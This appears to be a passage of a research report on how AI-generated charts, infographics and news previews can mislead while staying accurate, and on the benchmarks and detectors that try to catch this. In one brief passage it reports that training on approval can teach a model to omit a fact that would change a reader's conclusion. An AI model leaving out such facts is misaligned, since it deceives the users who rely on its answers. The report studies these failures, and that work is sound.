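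Another test found very little misleading text. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a study by Costello and colleagues that checked 128 of a persuasive chatbot's claims and found 99.2% true and one (0.8%) misleading. However, that chatbot was not trying to sell anything, and checking claims one at a time can miss paltering, because the fault may lie in which true claims the system chose. Each fact about the $268 vacuum cleaner, for example, could pass such a check.

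### Infographics that pass every check

Infographics combine text, data and pictures, so they can be used to audit combined outputs. For *IGenBench* (2026), Tang, Liu and colleagues gave ten image models 600 requests, each with a full table of data. A vision-language model then answered about nine yes-or-no questions on each result, such as whether the title was right and whether the bar sizes matched the numbers.

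Google's Nano Banana Pro did best, passing 90% of the individual checks, but only 49% of its infographics passed every check. If errors occurred independently, about 40% would have passed every check (0.9 to the power of 8.8), so the errors were somewhat concentrated in the same infographics. The next best model, Seedream 4.5, passed 61% of the individual checks. Newer image models have since appeared.

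The models did worst on completeness, where the pass rate was 21%. If a table lists sales in ten countries and the infographic shows correct bars for only nine, the infographic is accurate but incomplete. Leaving out a mid-ranked country may not matter, but leaving out the one with the highest sales would mislead readers about which country sells the most.

These checks can catch some misleading designs. For example, a bar chart with a truncated axis could fail the question about sizes. But Tang and colleagues supplied both the data and the design, so the test is weak evidence of what a model would select on its own. One request was for a German title meaning "Online dominates mail order". The test checked only whether the title appeared, so a model could get full marks for copying a title that exaggerated the data.

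*InfoAgent* (2026) comes closer to testing that. It supplies evidence with each request and counts the factual claims in the infographic that the evidence contradicts or doesn't support. It also rates how well each piece of text fits its picture. But the answer about the flood barrier could do well on both measures, because the barrier was finished in May, the street did flood, and a picture of a flood suits a sentence about flood defences.

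A limited search found no comparable 2026 audits of slides, video summaries or illustrated answers, though some may exist. To audit any of these, auditors would need to ask readers what they concluded from the text alone, the pictures alone and both together, as in the barrier example.

### What developers ask of their models

Two leading developers have published rules that cover misleading people with true statements. Anthropic's rules for its Claude models are called a constitution. thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists being truthful and being non-deceptive among the qualities the constitution requires. An answer can be truthful and still be deceptive, because the constitution's definition of deception includes deliberately creating a false impression through technically true statements or selective framing.

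OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Under the 2025 version, models were not to mislead users, either by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding. This is close to the earlier test for misleading omissions. Recommending the $268 vacuum cleaner would violate both companies' rules if the model deliberately left out the other filters.

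Both rules are written mainly for language, but they could reasonably apply to pictures. Anthropic's constitution covers deceptive things that Claude makes as well as deceptive statements, although its examples are essays, code and summaries. A model that crops the dry districts out of a flood map to alarm people is withholding information, just as it would be if it left them out of a paragraph. The rules give less guidance on ordinary choices, such as which street to draw or where to put the viewpoint, since every picture involves them.

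Both rules concern deliberate deception, so they also apply poorly to the problems found in audits of image sets. A generator may make nine in ten scientists male without any intent to deceive, and no single picture breaks either rule. To address this, developers would need a standard for the output as a whole, such as how closely pictures of an occupation match the demographics of the people who do it.

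### Whether adding text makes pictures safer

The main argument that text makes pictures safer is that a system that writes can explain what its picture can't show, such as that only ten streets are under water, that it invented the houses, or that nobody knows how deep the water is. Experiments by Whitehead and colleagues on correcting mistaken beliefs give this some support, since irrelevant or misleading pictures had little effect when the text stated the facts clearly.

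But correct text doesn't always have this effect. O'Brien's participants misread distorted charts despite an accurate paragraph beside them. Many people see a picture without reading anything, and rewriting a headline can fail when the misleading part is the image. Words can also make a picture more persuasive by telling people what it is evidence for. For example, people wouldn't take a picture of a flooded street as a sign that a barrier failed until someone mentioned the barrier.

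A study by Asad and colleagues suggests that a confident explanation could make a misleading output more dangerous. They showed people pairs of deceptive answers and asked which they would be more likely to follow. In 78% of the pairs, people chose the answer that the model had rated as easier to defend. Both answers were text, so the result doesn't measure how much words add to a picture.

The two views are compatible because they concern different sentences. Text protects readers when it includes the fact that would change their answer and they read it. Otherwise, it may only make the picture more convincing. A system that can write won't necessarily include that fact, and Liang and colleagues found that training on approval can teach a model to leave it out. A shopping assistant with the same training and an image generator could show the $268 vacuum cleaner in a spotless living room without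 telling the customer what filter it has.

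## Methods for detecting accurate but misleading outputs

A picture of the $268 vacuum cleaner in a spotless living room would mislead customers by leaving out a fact. Most tools for checking online content look for other things, such as traces of image-generating software or false statements. Some newer methods look for misleading designs and missing context, but they raise many false alarms or need information that viewers rarely have.

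### Tools that answer other questions

AI-image detectors look for traces that generators leave in an image's pixels. A watermark such as Google's SynthID is a hidden signal that a developer adds to its tool's output so that software can recognise that output later. A provenance record describes how, when and with what tools someone made an image. Fact-checkers often compare one statement at a time with the evidence.

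Two outputs could depict the town where ten of 100 streets are flooded. One is a genuine photograph of a flooded street with the headline "Flooding in the town". The other is an AI-drawn map that correctly marks all ten streets.

| Tool | Question it answers | Photograph of one street | AI-drawn map of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-image detector | Did software generate this? | No | Yes |
| Watermark | Did a particular company's tool make this? | No mark | Marked, if the tool adds one |
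| Provenance record | How and when did someone make this? | With a camera, today | With AI, today |
| Fact-check of single claims | Is each statement true? | Yes | Yes |

The first three tools give readers more reason to doubt the map than the photograph, although only the map leaves them with a correct view of the flooding. The fact-check doesn't distinguish between the two.

Tools that trace an image's origin are still useful when the origin is in question. A reliable date in a provenance record could expose last year's flood photograph when someone posts it as today's. But the record would not show that the photographer had driven past dry streets to take it. Prasad and Chakravarthi (2026) similarly point out in *MiD-VLM* that pixel-based detectors can miss a genuine photograph with a distorting caption, because nobody has altered the image.

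### Checking charts against rules

Careful readers can often spot a misleading chart by looking for features such as an axis that starts at 48 rather than 0 or runs upside down. In *Is this chart lying to me?*, Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025) tested how well software can find such features. They built Misviz, a collection of 2,604 real charts, about 69% of which contain one to three of 12 common misleading features.

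One of their methods is a rule checker that works from a table listing the label and position of every tick mark on an axis. If four evenly spaced tick marks are labeled 10, 20, 40 and 45, the values increase by 10, 20 and 5, so the checker flags inconsistent intervals. It has similar rules for truncated, inverted and dual axes, unevenly sized groups and items in an unusual order, but none for the other six misleaders, such as 3D effects.

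To test the checker with perfect information, Tonglet and colleagues used plotting software to draw synthetic charts from real tables. When the checker had the correct axis data, 99.7% of its flags were right (precision), and it flagged 52.2% of the misleading charts (recall). It missed the rest largely because it had no rules for them.

Real charts usually come as images without axis data, so another program has to read the axes first. The program the researchers trained for this worked well on synthetic charts but poorly on real ones, whose axes vary much more. The checker's precision fell to 63.1% and its recall to 20.4%. Since 69% of the charts were misleading, flagging charts at random would have given higher precision.

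The best classifier trained on the synthetic charts also did poorly on real charts. It correctly identified the misleader in 69.5% of misleading synthetic charts, but in only 12.3% of misleading real ones.

Rule checkers are best suited to the software that draws a chart, because it already has the axis data. An AI system that writes plotting code could run a checker before showing the chart. However, design rules apply regardless of the question a chart is meant to answer. For example, a rule that every axis must start at zero would flag a temperature chart that makes a fever easy to see.

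### Asking AI models whether a chart misleads

Vision-language models can check whether a chart is misleading using only its image and a list of misleaders to look for. On Misviz's real charts, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly classified 84.1% as misleading or not, compared with the 69% it would have scored by calling every chart misleading. It caught 94.3% of the misleading charts but, judging from its precision, also flagged nearly four in ten of the charts that were not misleading.

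Naming the fault was harder. The best model at this, OpenAI's o3, gave exactly the right misleaders for 58.8% of the misleading charts. Tonglet and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4.1's errors on real charts and found that 14 came from misapplying a definition, such as reporting dual axes in charts that had several lines but only one vertical axis. Another ten came from misjudging the size of bars or slices.

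These scores only partly measure how well models detect accurate but misleading charts. The most common misleader in Misviz, found in 32% of its charts, is a bar or other shape whose size does not match its value, which makes the chart inaccurate. Tonglet and colleagues also left out charts that mislead only through the claim someone makes about them, and flaws that require specialist knowledge to recognise. For example, a well-drawn chart of COVID-19 patients that omits the vaccination rate would not count as misleading in Misviz.

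Newer models are better at reading charts, but they still find faults that aren't there. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* that three recent models together had become better than the general public at answering ordinary questions about charts. They then gave the models 2,855 misleading charts and 285 corrected ones, with a list of ways a chart might mislead and the option of reporting none.

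| Model | Faults wrongly reported in 285 corrected charts | Average per chart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 250 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 418 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 625 | 2.2 |

Some of these reports may be matters of taste. The most common one across the three models was that something in the chart was too small, which depends on the screen and the reader. Claude's most common false report was cherry-picking, or selecting only convenient data. A chart alone is rarely enough to establish this, because the evidence is in the omitted data.

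Blasilli and Angelini tested 16 models on a harder collection of 2,336 tweets about COVID-19, half of them misleading. The tweets came from posts that Lisnic and colleagues had studied, so many paired good charts with bad arguments. Each model had to interpret the chart and decide whether it was misleading, without a list of misleaders. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, caught 86.3% of the misleading tweets, but its precision was only 56.4%, so it must have also flagged about two-thirds of the honest ones.

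Another model, Gemma 3, flagged 99.7% of the tweets. On a separate gallery of 130 charts, all misleading, it had the highest recall of any model, at 99.2%. A test without honest charts would make Gemma 3 look like the best detector, even though its verdicts barely distinguish misleading charts from honest ones.

The same problem makes other high scores hard to interpret. Das and Mueller (2025) gave Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5 a checklist of 74 possible flaws and report that their system, *MisVisFix*, identified 96% of the problems. According to Tonglet and colleagues, only about 20% of the charts in its dataset are honest. The system may be more useful for its corrections than its verdicts. It marks the faulty part of the chart, explains the problem and redraws the chart. If it misreads the chart, users can upload the original data. A reader can compare the two versions and ignore any flagged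 flaw that makes no difference.

### Whether a warning changes the conclusion

Detecting a misleading chart is useful only if it prevents a wrong conclusion. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that use websites on someone's behalf. For example, an agent might have to read a chart to choose which region should receive priority treatment. The study used 140 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same page, instructions and choices, but one had a clear chart and the other a misleading one.

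On average, 13 models completed 77.4% of the tasks with clear charts and 43.2% with misleading ones. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded with both versions in only 50.7% of the pairs. When an agent succeeded with the clear chart but failed with the misleading one, it chose what the misleading design suggested 89.4% of the time. The misleading charts therefore led the agents to particular false conclusions, rather than just making the tasks harder.

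A general warning about misleading charts raised the success rate of six models from 40.8% to 45.6%, far below the 76.4% they achieved with clear charts. In a separate test with GPT-5.4, written guidance on verifying charts corrected failures on 20 of the 140 misleading tasks but caused new failures on 17 others.

Listing a chart's values may work better than a warning. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 first chose groundwater, as the misleading chart suggested. It then listed the shares as 41.2% for surface water and 29.8% for groundwater, and changed its answer. One example doesn't show how often this works, but it fits Mahbub and colleagues' finding that writing out a chart's data before answering reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors. The method works even if no one suspects the chart. It can correct an impression created by the chart's design, but it can't supply data the chart omits.

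### Comparing a headline and image with the full article

A checker cannot detect a missing fact from a picture alone and has to compare the picture with another source. For news, that source can be the full article. Li and colleagues, who studied misleading news previews, built the MM-Misleading collection from 6,000 real news items. Each preview consists of a headline and an image.

In this method, a language model first receives only an article's preview (its headline and image) and describes what it shows and implies. The model then receives the full article and describes the event again. It compares the two descriptions and labels the preview misleading if the article substantially changes the nature of the event, its causes, who was responsible or how serious it was. Added detail alone does not make a preview misleading. This closely resembles the omission test, with the article standing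 in for the full facts.

In one case, the headline and photograph showed Turkish soldiers standing guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square, and the model inferred that they were keeping order. According to the article, the soldiers had been part of a failed coup, so the model labelled the preview misleading. One human annotator disagreed because the preview had already made them think of a coup. This method relies on a model's guess about what an audience believes, which consumer surveys measure.

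GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the items independently, and Li and colleagues kept only those on which the two models agreed, just over 84% of the total. Human annotators later agreed with 94% of the labels in the test set. But the results don't show how a detector would perform on the ambiguous items that a platform would also have to judge.

Some of the labels also depend on what a headline is for. One preview shows a photograph of the politician Bernie Sanders with a plain statement that he is campaigning in South Carolina, but the article is about anger at Wall Street among both Democrats and Republicans. The preview is misleading as a summary of the article, though the statement is an adequate caption for the photograph.

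Li and colleagues tested open models on 1,000 of the items, half of them misleading. They trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the other 5,000 and called the resulting system OMGuard. During training, the model received both descriptions of each event and learned to explain the difference before giving a verdict.

| Model | Misleading previews caught | Honest previews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0% | 0% |
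| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 71% | 32% |
| Llama3-VL-90B | 58% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| OMGuard | 88% | 16% |
| OMGuard without the image | 82% | 9% |

Most models missed many misleading previews even though they had the full article. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons at length caught more, but it also treated many harmless differences as misleading. OMGuard caught the most, and its overall accuracy was 86%. Qwen3-VL-235B, which is about 30 times larger and was not trained for this task, had the same accuracy. It missed more misleading previews than OMGuard but raised far fewer false alarms. Li and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models of 2026.

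In the last row, OMGuard caught fewer misleading previews without the image but also raised fewer false alarms, so its accuracy stayed at about 86%. These figures don't fully support their conclusion that images are essential for reliable detection. Removing the image seems mainly to have made OMGuard less likely to flag previews. This may be because most of the misleading previews left out background or conditions, and the headline and article are often enough to reveal such omissions.

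### Correcting a headline when the image misleads

The image mattered more when Li and colleagues tried to correct the previews. They had GPT-5 rewrite the misleading headlines with at most three extra words, then ran the three-step check again. The rewrites succeeded in 78% of cases overall. The success rate was 88% when a language model had judged the headline to be mainly at fault, but 46% when it had judged the image to be. These rates imply that the image was mainly at fault in roughly a quarter of the cases.

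A photograph of a riot could fall into the second group if it illustrates an article about a largely peaceful protest. Many readers will still remember the riot even if an editor adds "mostly peaceful" to the headline.

Li and colleagues used AI to generate replacement images for 20 previews that no new headline had fixed, and 90% of the previews then passed the check. But they did not verify whether the new images were accurate, so a replacement could remove a misleading impression by showing a scene that never happened. They recommend that editors instead look for a more representative photograph in their archives.

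The rewriting tests also suggest that a note naming the missing fact would help an editor much more than a bare "misleading" label. When a model was told only that a preview was misleading, it corrected 17% of the headlines. With good explanations of what was missing, even untrained models corrected 86% on average when they could rewrite freely. These tests used headlines that GPT-5 had already fixed, so the rates would probably be lower for a random selection.

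### When the article is missing

An image in a private message may not come with an article. *Seeing Through Deception* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much detectors depend on having one. Its dataset, DeceptionDecoded, contains 12,000 versions of 2,000 real news items. GPT-4o played a creator planning how to influence a particular area of society, such as public health. It then rewrote the caption or described a new image for a generator to make. Some versions misled subtly, some seriously, and others stayed faithful to the article.

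GPT-4o detected 70.2% of the subtly misleading captions when given the image, caption and article, but only 21.8% without the article. For seriously misleading captions, the rate fell from 93.3% to 51.6%. A model given only an image and its caption can therefore miss that the caption is misleading when the two fit each other.

Misleading images were harder to detect than misleading captions. Even when given the article, GPT-4o caught only 51.7% of the subtle misleading images. In a pilot test of 200 subtle cases, it caught 66% of wholly generated pictures but 48% of real photographs that another AI tool had edited. Edited photographs may leave fewer clues because they keep most of the original scene.

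Hints about whether to trust an item also strongly affected models' judgments. A hint that a news item might be distorted raised GPT-4o's detection of misleading versions from 71.1% to 87.6% but lowered its accuracy on honest versions from 82.3% to 61.1%. A platform that prompts its detector to look for distortion may therefore catch more misleading posts only by wrongly flagging more honest ones.

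DeceptionDecoded is a useful test of whether models can recognise a creator's purpose, because the researchers assigned each purpose in advance, whereas the purpose behind a real post is usually unknown. An intent detector would also be unsuitable for accidental cases, such as when a landlord's AI tool repairs the walls while adding furniture. Some versions in the collection are false, including a caption that attributes collapsing icebergs to secret nuclear tests without any support from the article. A model may find these easier to detect than a true caption that omits a fact. The 14 models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may score higher.

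### Finding a photograph's original context

If no article is supplied, a checker can search for one. *NepOOC-M* (2026) describes this as one approach to out-of-context detection, which deals with genuine images whose captions place them in a different setting. A system might search the web for earlier copies of a photograph and compare their captions with the new one. Other systems look only for inconsistencies between the photograph and its caption.

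*MultiCaption* (2026) gives the example of a photograph from a 2016 incident that people reused with English and Urdu captions about an unrelated event in 2023. A system that finds the original caption can expose the false ones even if the photograph is unaltered. *MultiCaption* collects pairs of claims about the same image from professional fact-checks so that models can learn to recognise when two captions conflict.

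Prasad and Chakravarthi's model judges whether a caption and image belong together and marks the misleading words in the caption. It achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.97 out of 1. But a model can sometimes score well by picking up accidental clues in the captions, which might not exist in real posts. *NepOOC-M* found that text alone was often enough to identify the altered pairs in its own collection, and attributed this largely to how the collection was made.

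Out-of-context detection catches only some accurate pictures that mislead. It can detect yesterday's photograph when the schoolboy sends it to his mother, if a dated copy exists. It would find no conflict between a photograph of a street flooded today and its correct caption, even if every other street in the town were dry. Newly generated pictures are also difficult because there is no original event to find, and a search that returns nothing does not establish whether the picture gives a fair impression.

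### How many flags would be right

In most of these tests, the share of misleading items was far higher than it would probably be in ordinary use. Half of the previews in MM-Misleading's test set are misleading, as are 69% of the charts in Misviz. When misleading items are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the items a detector flags.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 news previews are misleading. OMGuard would catch 88% of those 50, which is 44. It would also flag 16% of the 950 honest previews, which is 152. Of its 196 flags, only 44 would be right, or about 22%. In general,

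share of flags that are right = *rb* / [*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

where *b* is the share of items that are misleading, *r* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of honest items that it wrongly flags. The table applies the same assumption to other detectors. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, *f* comes from their precision and recall in the original tests.

| Detector | Misleading items caught, out of 50 | Honest items flagged, out of 950 | Share of flags that are right |
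|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B, previews | 38 | 38 | 50% |
| OMGuard without the image, previews | 41 | 86 | 32% |
| OMGuard, previews | 44 | 152 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1, charts | 47 | about 370 | 11% |
| GPT-5.4, tweets with charts | 43 | about 630 | 6% |

OMGuard catches more of the misleading previews than the other models, but Qwen3-VL-235B's flags would be right about twice as often as OMGuard's. GPT-5.4's flags would be right hardly more often than flags assigned at random, which would be right 5% of the time.

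The 5% is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. Lisnic and colleagues found a design violation or reasoning error in 2,373 of 9,958 tweets, or 24%. At that rate, about 29% of GPT-5.4's flags would be right. The calculation also assumes that detectors work as well on everyday material as they did in the tests. That assumption is probably too optimistic for previews, since the test left out ambiguous items.

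Whether 22% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged items. An editor who checks a headline before publication can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, while a missed problem may mislead thousands of readers, so OMGuard's high recall could be worth the extra work. A platform that automatically put public warnings on everything OMGuard flagged would wrongly label 152 honest previews out of 1,000. These warnings could reduce belief in true stories, as labels on generated images did in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues.

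A platform could instead send flagged items to human reviewers. If each review took five minutes, reviewers would need a little over 16 hours to check the 196 flags and would find 44 misleading previews. Checking the 76 flags from Qwen3-VL-235B would take them just over six hours, about ten hours less, and they would find 38 misleading previews, six fewer.

### What a checker needs to know

The methods differ most in the information they need.

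| Method | Information it needs | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checker for charts | Exact axis data | The software that drew the chart |
| Vision-language model for chart design | The chart and definitions of misleaders | Anyone who sees the chart |
| Check for selective data | The data that the chart leaves out | The chart's maker, or a public source |
| Preview comparison | The full article | The publisher, or a platform that can open the link |
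| Out-of-context detection | An earlier copy with a reliable caption | Anyone who can search for it, if it exists |

Omitted context is usually the hardest information to obtain. A viewer can recheck a chart's axis, but can't tell from a photograph of one flooded street how many others are dry. A platform may have the link to an article but be unable to read it because of a paywall. A screenshot often removes both the link and any explanation beside the original picture.

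If both the preview and the full article leave out that nine in ten streets are dry, the two descriptions will match and the preview will pass the check. To catch the omission, the checker would need an independent source, such as the council's count of flooded streets. The article is also less useful for comparison if it is selective, as it would be if a campaigner wrote it.

AI systems that search the web before producing an illustrated answer could have an advantage here, because they already have the pages they found. A developer could run the same kind of comparison before the user sees the answer. One model would describe what the text and picture suggest together, another would describe what the retrieved pages support, and a third would look for important differences. In the flood barrier example, this might reveal that the street in the picture is on the unprotected side of the river.

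Such a check could still fail if the search returned only dramatic reports. It might also miss facts available to the system outside those pages, such as a product database listing every vacuum cleaner's filter type. An outside auditor would need access to the same material.

Sometimes no one has the fact needed to judge whether an output misleads. If no one has counted the flooded streets, for example, a checker can't determine whether a photograph of one flooded street exaggerates the flood. It can still report that the photograph shows one street and that no count is available.
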